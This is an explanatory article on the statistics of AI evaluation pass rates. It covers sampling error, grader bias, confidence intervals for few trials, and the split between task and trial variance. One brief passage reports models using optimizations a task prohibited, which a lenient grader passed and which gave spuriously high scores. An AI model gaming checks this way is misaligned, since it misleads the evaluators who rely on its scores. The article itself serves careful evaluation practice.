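# Estimating a pass rate from few trials with an imperfect grader: sampling error, grader bias and threshold decisions

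## What a pass rate measures and the two ways it can be wrong

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it a set of problems and marking each attempt pass or fail. The pass rate is the share of attempts that passed. Developers use pass rates to compare models and follow progress. Some also set a threshold for the pass rate and use it to decide whether to release a model or whether to add safeguards.

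Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names the parts of an evaluation. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task, and evaluators often run several trials of the same task because a language model's output varies from run to run. A grader marks the trial. It can be a person, a second language model (called a judge) working from a rubric, or code, such as a suite of unit tests that checks the program the system wrote. The threshold, written τ, is the true pass rate at which the decision changes.

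xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set thresholds of this kind, making deployment conditional on two rates. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, and be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Both rates count undesirable behavior, so lower is better, but the statistics are the same as for a pass rate. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June 2026, describes acceptance in terms of risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgment that includes how reliable the evaluation methods were.

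Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 45 hard software-engineering problems, with a threshold of a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials and graded by unit tests. The model's system card, the safety and capability document released with it in February 2026, reports that it solved 21.24 problems on average, or 47%. It needed more than 22.5. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had solved 21, as Anthropic reported in November 2025. The test is part of a checkpoint by which Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 Security Standard, one tier in its scheme of protections, in place or nearly so. The result mattered little for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had already met that standard. But the model was only 1.26 problems below the threshold. If the unit tests had wrongly rejected two correct solutions in a typical round of 45, and wrongly accepted none, the model's real average would have been above it.

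### Three quantities behind one number

The phrase "pass rate" covers three different things:

- The **true pass rate**, θ, is the share of trials that would pass under the standard the evaluators mean to apply.
- The **grader pass rate**, p, is the share the grader would pass if the number of independent trials were unlimited.
- The **observed pass rate**, p̂ (read "p-hat"), is the share the grader passed in the n trials that the evaluators actually ran.

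Evaluators observe only p̂, the share of trials the grader passes, but a threshold is meant to separate systems by θ, the rate at which they actually succeed. As independent trials accumulate, p̂ approaches p, the probability that the grader passes a trial, which is also unobserved. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same symbols and points out that p̂, the figure usually reported, estimates p, which generally differs from θ when the judge makes mistakes.

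The total error therefore splits in two:

p̂ − θ = (p̂ − p) + (p − θ)

This equation holds simply because p cancels, and it is useful because the two differences have separate causes. The **sampling error**, p̂ − p, comes from chance in a finite number of trials. It is positive in some runs and negative in others, and it averages out to zero over many runs. The **grader bias**, B = p − θ, comes from wrong verdicts that do not offset each other. It stays the same in every run with the same system, tasks and grader.

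Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, call this second quantity "judge bias" and define it as the expected value of the judge's score minus the true score. They write that when this bias is large, the judge's score misrepresents the model's performance "even with large sample sizes". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a statistical toolkit for evaluating compressed models, makes the same split for a single test item, treating the observed value as the quantity of interest plus judge error when a model does the judging.

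All three rates also depend on which tasks the evaluators have in mind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, the report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance across a broader population of similar questions. Anthropic's 50% threshold applies to 45 particular problems. A claim about hard software work in general concerns a different θ, and an estimate of it is subject to chance in which problems the evaluators picked as well as in each attempt.

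### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A grader can fail a trial that should pass or pass one that should fail. These errors have different causes, so they are measured separately. **Sensitivity**, q1, is the probability that the grader passes a trial that truly passes. **Specificity**, q0, is the probability that it fails a trial that truly fails. Both terms are also used in medical screening, where tests miss some sick patients and flag some healthy ones.

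Graders often lose sensitivity for mundane reasons. On CORE-Bench, Anthropic found a grader that marked down the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on the benchmark. After Anthropic fixed several faults, including ambiguous task descriptions, and ran the model in a less constrained scaffold (the software through which a model takes actions), the score was 95%. The 53-point gain shows that the test itself can contribute a good deal to a low score, but it doesn't measure grader error, because an unknown part of it came from the scaffold change.

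A grader with imperfect specificity also passes some work that should fail. In one test, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 make a piece of low-level code run faster. Older variants of the task prohibited certain optimizations, but Anthropic found that recent models often used them anyway and that the grader did not reject the results. Anthropic called the scores "spuriously high" and no longer treats those variants as reliable.

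Now take a system with a true pass rate of θ = 0.45 and a threshold of τ = 0.50. The system is below the line. Give it a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, so that the grader passes 95% of true passes and fails 80% of true failures. In 100 trials with 45 true passes and 55 true failures, the verdicts come out on average like this:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
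|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly passes** | 42.75 | 2.25 | 45 |
| **Truly fails** | 11 | 44 | 55 |
| **Total** | 53.75 | 46.25 | 100 |

The grader passes 53.75 trials in 100, so p = 0.5375 and the bias is B = +0.0875. This bias makes a system that belongs below the threshold appear above it, even without sampling error. It arises because the grader wrongly passes 11 trials and wrongly fails only 2.25. If those two numbers were equal, the errors would cancel and the pass rate would be correct, even though many individual grades would be wrong. The balance between them depends on θ, so the same grader can have a different bias on a different system.

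Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader's high agreement with the truth does not rule out a substantial bias in the pass rate. This grader agrees with the truth in 42.75 + 44 = 86.75 trials out of 100, which a team would probably find reassuring. But with that agreement and a θ of 0.45, the bias could be as large as 13.25 percentage points in either direction, depending on how the mistakes divide between false passes and false fails.

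Sampling error then comes on top. Suppose three teams each run 100 trials of this system with this grader:

| Observed pass rate p̂ | Sampling error p̂ − p | Grader bias p − θ | Total error p̂ − θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | +0.0425 | +0.0875 | +0.13 |
| 0.50 | −0.0375 | +0.0875 | +0.05 |
| 0.45 | −0.0875 | +0.0875 | 0 |

The team that observed 0.45 has exactly the right answer because an unlucky draw happened to offset a lenient grader. The team can't know this, since each team has only a single p̂ and can't work out the values in the other columns from it.

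### Intervals, confidence and coverage

The standard way to express sampling error is to report an interval around p̂. The **radius**, r, is the half-width of this interval at a stated confidence level, and it accounts for sampling error alone. For 100 trials and a rate near one half, the radius at 95% confidence is about 0.10, so a team that observed 0.54 would report roughly 0.44 to 0.64.

The 95%, which people routinely misread, describes the procedure that produced the interval. If a thousand teams each ran their own 100 trials of the same system with the same grader and built an interval by the same method, the intervals would differ because the samples differ, and about 950 of them should contain p. Any one interval either contains p or doesn't, and the team that built it can't tell which.

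**Coverage** is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value. The confidence level is the coverage that the procedure is supposed to have. Actual coverage can be lower for two unrelated reasons. The procedure may rely on an approximation that works badly with few trials, or the interval may estimate the wrong quantity. With an imperfect grader, an interval centred on p̂ with radius r estimates p, so it can contain p in 95% of runs but contain θ much less often.

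*AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for AI agents, uses an interval that accounts for sampling error but not grader error. In its worked example, an agent faces a threshold of 0.85 and gets 50 trials, and the 95% interval begins at 0.789. Because part of the interval lies below the threshold, the framework returns "Inconclusive" instead of forcing a pass or a fail. This is better than only comparing p̂ with the threshold. But the framework's proof defines the true pass rate as the agent's rate with a particular evaluator, which is p. The statistical guarantee therefore covers whether this evaluator would pass the agent often enough in the long run, not whether the evaluator is right. With a threshold of 0.50 and enough trials, the system with θ = 0.45 would get a statistically confident "Pass" from its lenient grader.

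### What counts as a true pass

In general, θ is defined only relative to a **reference standard**, meaning the rule, or the people applying it, whose verdict the evaluators agree to accept as final. The discussion so far has treated θ as a plain fact about the system, which is nearly true for tasks such as sorting a list, where the program either sorts it or doesn't.

In an airline-booking problem from the benchmark τ2-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen. Anthropic notes that the model "failed" the evaluation as written. If the standard is the written criteria, this trial is a true failure and the grader was correct. If the standard is what served the customer, the trial is a true pass and the grader made a mistake that counts against its sensitivity. θ, q1 and q0 therefore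 all depend on the choice of standard, even when the transcript and verdict stay the same.

Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. That is a good rule, but experts don't agree that well on a lot of interesting work. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays, human raters assigned proficiency levels. Their exact agreement averaged 78% on the essays that all four scoring models got right and 63% on the essays that all four got wrong. These are graded levels rather than pass/fail marks, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a pass rate. Still, the human raters agreed less on the essays that the models got wrong, so the standard for judging the models was least settled there. The models came closer to the gold standard than the human raters did, but the paper warns against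 reading that as superhuman performance.

Lee and colleagues assume that human disagreement is absent or that a protocol fixed beforehand resolves it, and they treat the outcome as ground truth. This gives θ the definite value that the mathematics requires, but it doesn't ensure that the protocol's verdicts are right.

Raters, human or model, whose verdicts helped to make the reference labels will tend to look more accurate against them than they are. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes an audit of its own graders, for which its authors labelled 300 model replies without knowing which model had written each one or what the grader had decided. They then adjudicated the labels to produce a final set, which drew on some labels from Claude. Claude's agreement with that set is therefore partly agreement with itself, and the paper counts only the 97.3% agreement from before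 adjudication as independent.

A reference standard can also contain errors that comparing the grader with it won't reveal. Suppose the experts who identified the example system's 45 true passes were too generous, and 3 of those solutions would break in real use. Then θ is 0.45 by the experts' standard but 0.42 by the standard of real use. The grader's measured bias stays at +0.0875, and neither the sampling error nor the grader bias includes the experts' 3 mistakes.

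## How wide sampling error is when trials are few

A team can bound the sampling error before it runs a single trial, knowing only how many trials it will run. The bound comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Take n independent trials, each with a score between 0 and 1. The probability that the observed pass rate p̂ misses the grader pass rate p by r or more is at most

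2e^(−2nr²)

Write δ for the chance of a miss that the team will accept, so that 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. Setting the expression equal to δ and solving for r gives the radius:

r = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

At 95% confidence this comes to 1.36/√n.

The proof uses both conditions, independent trials and bounded scores. Let Xᵢ be the score of trial i, and let s be any positive number. Then p̂ exceeds p by r or more exactly when e^(s·Σ(Xᵢ − p)) is at least e^(snr). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average M reaches a level L with probability at most M/L. So the probability of overshooting by r or more is at most the average of e^(s·Σ(Xᵢ − p)), divided by e^(snr). The trials are independent, so that average is a product of n averages, one for each trial. Each of these is at most e^(s²/8) because every score lies between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8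 − snr), which is smallest at s = 4r, where it equals e^(−2nr²). The same bound holds for undershooting, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

This analysis does not require a normal distribution, or even the same chance of passing on every trial. If a fixed benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, p is the average chance of passing across them. The team must fix n in advance, though, because stopping as soon as the running pass rate looks good raises the chance of a miss above δ.

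| Trials n | Hoeffding radius, 95% | Normal approximation at p̂ = 0.5, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.429 | 0.310 |
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| 200 | 0.096 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| 4,000 | 0.021 | 0.015 |

Halving the Hoeffding radius takes four times as many trials, because the radius is proportional to 1/√n. Going from 50 trials to 200 reduces it from 0.192 to 0.096, and halving it again takes 800. Suppose a system has a true pass rate of 0.45, the threshold is 0.50 and the grader is perfect. Reducing the radius to the 0.05 gap between the pass rate and the threshold takes 738 trials. For a system with a true pass rate of 0.475, matching the gap takes 2,952. Raising the confidence level has a smaller effect, as going from 95% to 99% widens the radius by only 20%.

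### Four narrower intervals

Hoeffding's radius is the same at every pass rate, which makes it wider than it needs to be. The variance of a single pass-or-fail trial is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only 0.0475 when p = 0.05. Several other intervals take this difference in variance into account.

The most common is the Wald interval, also called the normal approximation:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

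The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions. The interval is unreliable with few trials because the formula uses p̂ to estimate the spread as well as the center. If all ten trials pass, the estimated spread is zero, so the interval has zero width.

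Wilson's interval, from 1927, contains every value of p that would put the observed p̂ within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from p instead of p̂. That condition is a quadratic in p, and with z = 1.96 its solutions are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The center of the interval moves from p̂ toward 0.5, noticeably when n is small, and the limits always stay between 0 and 1.

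Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. After k passes in n trials, the lower limit is the pass rate at which k or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer passes would have that probability. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and usually more often.

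A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the team believed about p before the trials. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible, the updated belief after k passes in n trials follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, p has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which is how people often misread a confidence interval.

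| 95% interval | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 45 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0–0.43 | 0–0.73 | 0.17–1 | 0.31–0.59 |
| Wald | 0–0 | 0.02–0.58 | 0.30–0.90 | 0.35–0.55 |
| Wilson | 0–0.28 | 0.11–0.60 | 0.31–0.83 | 0.36–0.55 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0–0.31 | 0.07–0.65 | 0.26–0.88 | 0.35–0.55 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0–0.28 | 0.11–0.61 | 0.31–0.83 | 0.36–0.55 |

With 45 passes in 100 trials, the last four methods agree to within 0.01. With ten trials they differ more, and the Wald interval for zero passes has zero width, as if the pass rate were known to be exactly zero.

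### How often the intervals contain the true rate

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT means central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these intervals on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. At 100 trials, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

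The shortfall is much worse with fewer trials. For the same spread of true rates, the "95%" Wald interval has a coverage of about 77% for ten trials and 50% for three, by direct calculation. Most of the loss comes from datasets where all trials pass or all fail. When true rates are spread evenly, all eleven possible counts in ten trials are equally likely, so 2 datasets in 11 give a zero-width interval, which misses the true rate. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, has the same defect, because resampling ten passes can only produce ten passes.

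The Wilson and beta intervals did well at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. The beta interval had an advantage in this test because the simulation drew its true rates from the interval's own prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. But the Wilson interval also did well, and it has no prior. The team also tested other distributions of true rates, and rates fixed at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. A mismatched prior made some of the beta intervals too wide when data were scarce, but their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the Wald interval.

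The Wald interval's coverage also depends on the true rate, which an average over all rates doesn't show. With 100 trials and a true rate of 0.5, its coverage is 94%, which is close enough for most purposes. At a true rate of 0.05 it drops to 88%, while Wilson's is 97%. So a team with a few hundred trials and a threshold near one half can use almost any of these formulas. But Wald won't work for a team that has to show a rate below 1 in 20, as xAI's 2025 framework required for restricted queries. Clopper–Pearson may be the better choice there despite its width, because its coverage guarantee holds at every true rate, not just on average.

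Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions, but they point out that many current benchmarks are far smaller. AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use as a test, has 15 problems, and MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, has 75.

### Three runs in ten against six in ten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test called The Last Ones, in which a model tries to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded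 in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

The success rate appears to have doubled in a month, but any rate between 0.26 and 0.65 is compatible with the results from both checkpoints. AISI gave no intervals for these counts, but the exact Clopper–Pearson intervals are about 0.07 to 0.65 for the first checkpoint and 0.26 to 0.88 for the second.

Two intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a difference. Fisher's exact test compares the counts directly. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, their 9 successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts, and a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur 37% of the time. A method that combines their Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval of −0.12 to 0.60 for the difference between the two rates, so the newer checkpoint could be anywhere from 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better.

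This means only that ten runs each are too few to show a difference. If the institute had seen the same shares in 30 runs per checkpoint (9 and 18 successes), the interval for the difference would have run from about 0.05 to 0.50 and excluded zero. With the uniform prior, the actual ten runs each give a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate, which is decent evidence but far from proof. Other evidence also points to a real gap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, found the early version close to GPT-5.5 and the later one about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

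Sampling error also affects leaderboards. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for computing intervals and significance tests, includes a re-analysis of a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### When no trial passes

The institute's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI lists every other model at 0 of 10.

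Ten failures don't establish a success rate of zero. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At n = 10 the exact limit is 0.26 and the rule gives 0.30. At n = 100 they are 0.0295 and 0.03. The rule always overestimates the limit, which is the safer error if a pass means a dangerous capability.

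So a model with no successes in ten attempts could still succeed about one time in four. Nor do the counts on Cooling Tower alone rule out chance as the explanation for 3 of 10 against 0 of 10, since Fisher's test gives a split that uneven a probability of 21%. (The 0.31 in the table above for zero passes is higher than 0.26 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end. Its upper limit is about 3.7/n.)

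The same formula gives the number of trials needed to test against a low threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, a team needs 59 independent queries, none of which the model answers. If the model answers one, the team needs 93 in total. Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to this task because its bound is loose when the pass rate is near zero. After zero passes in 100 trials, its two-sided 95% radius is 0.136, more than four times the rule-of-three limit of 0.03.

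The rule also gives a lower limit when every trial passes. Among the cyber tasks that AISI uses to track progress over time, six would take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If those six were a random draw from all such tasks, the lower limit for the model's average success rate on them would be 0.05^(1/6), or 0.61. Here n is six, however many attempts the model made at each task. AISI notes that a larger sample could include long tasks that models find harder or easier.

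### More tasks or more trials of each task

The ten attempts at The Last Ones were all trials of one task. They help estimate how often the model can take over that network, but another network of the same size might be much easier or much harder, and even ten thousand more attempts at this one wouldn't show which.

Suppose evaluators draw K tasks at random from a larger population and run m trials of each. Every task has its own pass probability. The variance of the observed pass rate is then

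(between-task variance)/K + (average within-task variance)/(Km)

The between-task variance measures how much the pass probabilities differ from task to task. The within-task variance comes from chance in each attempt, and is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for a task with pass probability pᵢ. Repeating the same tasks increases m, which shrinks only the within-task term. Miller described this split for language-model evaluations in 2024.

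Take a population in which the system passes half of the tasks 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. The mean is 0.5. Every task lies 0.35 from the mean, so the between-task variance is 0.35² = 0.1225. The within-task variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. With 20 tasks, the standard error falls like this as trials are added:

| Trials per task m | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
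| 1 | 20 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.079 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.078 |

Going from one trial to ten on each of the 20 tasks multiplies the bill by ten and cuts the standard error by about a quarter. More trials on the same tasks cannot bring it below 0.078. The same 200 trials would give a standard error of 0.061 if spread over 40 tasks with five trials each, or 0.035 over 200 different tasks with one trial each. Ten trials on each of 20 tasks give about the same standard error as one trial on each of 37 tasks.

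Teams repeat tasks anyway because running a model again costs far less than creating another good task. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a benchmark of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract.

Treating all 200 verdicts as independent is a serious mistake. It gives a standard error of 0.035 and a 95% interval of ±0.07, when the correct interval is about ±0.16. Miller warns against this pooling and recommends averaging the trials within each task, then computing the standard error from the spread of the K averages. That spread already includes both the variance between tasks and the variance between trials of the same task, so the team doesn't have to estimate them separately.

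Different questions can be related in the same way. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller computed standard errors that allow for such clusters. On DROP, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

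Even the corrected standard error is too small when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions and found that neither the plain nor the clustered version of the normal approximation had the right coverage with little data. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own pass rate had the right coverage at every sample size they tested. The ±0.16 for 20 tasks is probably a little too narrow.

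If the claim concerns only the tasks in the test, the sampling error has no between-task term. In Anthropic's 45-problem test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model's average was 0.028 below the threshold. If the 45 problems vary as much as the tasks in the example and each had ten trials, that gap is smaller than the 95% radius, which is about 0.03 for a claim about those 45 problems and about 0.11 for a claim about hard software work in general.

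Miller gave the theory but no data on how large the two components are in practice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both using millions of individual results from many benchmarks. He calls the between-task component data noise and the within-task component prediction noise. His main finding is that prediction noise is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the standard error from data noise was about one sixth of that from prediction noise when he compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint.

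These figures are for the difference between two models' scores on the same tasks. Similar models tend to do badly on the same tasks, so most of the between-task variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. That variation remains when a single pass rate is compared with a fixed threshold, so repeated trials help less.

For a single model, Wang's data suggest a more even split. He found that pass probabilities across tasks fit a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's mean accuracy. The variance of this distribution is p(1 − p)/2, half the total variance of one trial. At a mean of 0.5, the variance is 0.125 between tasks and 0.125 within them, close to the figures in the worked example. With an even split, unlimited repeats reduce the standard error by at most 29%. Miller had illustrated the formula with pass probabilities spread evenly between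 0 and 1, which puts only a third of the variance between tasks and raises the maximum reduction to 42%. For strong models, the limit may be below 29%, because Wang found that as accuracy rises, tasks increasingly divide into ones that models nearly always pass and ones they nearly always fail. His fit also pools models of similar accuracy, which would smooth out some of the variation that a single model shows.

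Wang also objects to intervals that leave out the variation between tasks. One example is Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents, whose intervals reflect only how much scores vary when the same tasks are run again. He accepts such an interval when an evaluation is meant to measure performance only on those particular tasks, as in a driving test with published questions, but most evaluations are meant to measure more than that.

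Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, reduces within-task variance but can increase between-task variance and change the average score. At temperature zero, the model in principle gives the same answer every time, so it always passes a true-or-false question it used to get right 60% of the time and always fails one it used to get right 40% of the time. Miller shows that if pass probabilities were evenly spread between 0 and 1, the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the trials can't reduce it. If they were evenly spread between 1/3 and 1, the average score also rises from 0.67 to 0.75, so the team is measuring a different quantity. Wang saw the shift in variance when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while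 the total hardly changed.

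## How wrong verdicts shift the value being estimated

The grader in the running example turns a true pass rate of 0.45 into a grader pass rate of 0.5375. What it does to other systems follows from the two ways a trial can earn a pass. The trial truly passes, with probability θ, and the grader agrees, with probability q1. Or the trial truly fails, with probability 1 − θ, and the grader passes it anyway, with probability 1 − q0. Adding these gives

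p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

and subtracting θ gives the bias:

B = (1 − q0)(1 − θ) − (1 − q1)θ

Here (1 − q0)(1 − θ) is the share of all trials that the grader wrongly passes, and (1 − q1)θ is the share it wrongly fails. In the example these are 0.11 and 0.0225, and their difference is 0.0875, as before.

Collecting the terms in θ shows that p is a straight line:

p = (1 − q0) + Jθ, where J = q1 + q0 − 1

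The slope J is Youden's J, a measure of test quality that the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The example grader has J = 0.75, so p = 0.20 + 0.75θ:

| True pass rate θ | Grader pass rate p | Bias B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.5375 | +0.0875 |
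| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9125 | −0.0375 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

A system that solves nothing gets 0.20 and a system that solves everything gets 0.95, so the grader multiplies real differences by J = 0.75. A real improvement of 10 percentage points is measured as 7.5. Comparing two systems with the same grader removes the constant 0.20, but the measured difference is still too small, and detecting it takes about 1/J², or 1.8, times as many trials.

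The bias changes sign where the wrong passes and wrong fails balance, at

θ = (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1)

which is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 here. The grader flatters systems below that point and marks down systems above it. The location depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. This grader is four times as likely to pass a true failure as to fail a true pass, which puts the crossing at four fifths. Lee and colleagues use a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, a ratio of three to one, and get a crossing at 0.75. A test suite that sometimes rejects valid solutions but never accepts a bad one has its crossing at zero, so it marks down every system that solves anything.

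With a threshold of 0.50, the grader's errors place every system with a true pass rate between 0.40 and 0.50 above the threshold when it should be below. A team that knew q1 and q0 could invert the formula to recover θ, but most teams know neither.

### Random mistakes do not average out

A grader with no prejudice toward passing or failing can still bias the estimated pass rate, even over many trials. Each mistake on a true failure adds a pass, and each mistake on a true pass removes one. If the grader is equally likely to err on either kind of trial, these mistakes cancel on average only when true passes and true failures are equally common. Errors in measurements such as length can cancel over many trials because each error is as likely to be too long as too short.

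Suppose the grader flips each correct verdict with probability e, whatever the answer. Then q1 and q0 both equal 1 − e, and the formula becomes

p = θ + e(1 − 2θ)

When the grader wrongly fails true passes and wrongly passes true failures at the same rate e, the observed pass rate is unbiased only if the true pass rate θ is 0.5. For example, suppose e = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. Out of 1,000 trials, 50 truly pass and the grader fails 5 of them, while 950 truly fail and the grader passes 95 of them. The grader therefore reports 140 passes, a rate of 0.14, which is almost three times the true rate. At θ = 0.95, the same grader reports a rate of 0.86.

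Random flips therefore do the most harm when a threshold is close to 0 or 1. For example, xAI's 2025 limit was an answer rate of 1 in 20 on restricted queries. If the grader flips one verdict in ten, a model that answers none of these queries would have a reported rate of 0.10 on average, so a model could meet the limit only by luck.

Epidemiologists run into the same problem. Grellety and Golden (2016), in *The Effect of Random Error on Diagnostic Accuracy*, simulated surveys of child malnutrition and added random errors to the body measurements. Even without a bias towards finding malnutrition, the errors inflated the reported prevalence, because they widened the spread of the measurements and pushed more children past the diagnostic cutoff. As a rough illustration, if the true measurements follow a bell curve and the cutoff is two standard deviations below the mean, about 2.3% of children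 fall below it. Adding random error with half that standard deviation raises the figure to 3.7%, because there are far more children just above the cutoff to misclassify than there are children below it.

The same thing can happen when a language model scores answers from 1 to 10 and the evaluators set a pass mark. If most answers deserve a score just under the mark, noise that is unbiased on the ten-point scale still produces extra passes.

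### What a majority of repeated verdicts can fix

The formula for p uses only average error rates, so it cannot distinguish a grader whose errors vary from one marking to the next from a grader that gets the same answers wrong every time. Suppose an erratic grader has a 10% chance of error on every answer, while a consistent grader is always wrong on one answer in ten and always right on the rest. If each marks every answer once, both have the same expected pass rate, provided the consistent grader makes mistakes at the same rate on true passes and true failures. Marking every answer twice would reveal the difference, because the erratic grader's two verdicts would differ on 18% of answers and the consistent grader's would always match.

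The obvious remedy for an erratic grader is to ask it several times about the same answer and take the majority. Let a be the probability of a wrong verdict on one particular answer. If the repeats are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3a² − 2a³

At a = 0.1, a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.028, and a majority of five with probability 0.009. At a = 1, the majority is always wrong. Voting makes things worse when the grader is wrong more than half the time on an answer. At a = 0.6, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of eleven 75%. With enough repeats, the vote settles on the grader's most frequent verdict for that answer, even if that verdict is wrong.

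The example grader passes 20% of true failures, which could happen in several ways. The table shows the long-run pass rate for the system with θ = 0.45 under three of them. In all three, the grader wrongly fails 5% of true passes because of a fixed fault that repeats don't affect.

| How the grader treats true failures | One verdict | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Unlimited repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
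| Passes each one 20% of the time | 0.538 | 0.485 | 0.459 | 0.428 |
| Always passes the same 20% | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| Passes a third of them 60% of the time, never the rest | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.553 | 0.611 |

If the grader's mistakes are erratic, taking the majority of three verdicts is enough to bring the system's reported rate back below the threshold. Unlimited repeats lower the rate too far, to 0.428, because they remove all the wrong passes that had been offsetting the wrong fails. If the mistakes are fixed, repeats change nothing. If the grader is more likely than not to pass a third of the failures, each extra vote pushes the reported rate further above the true rate.

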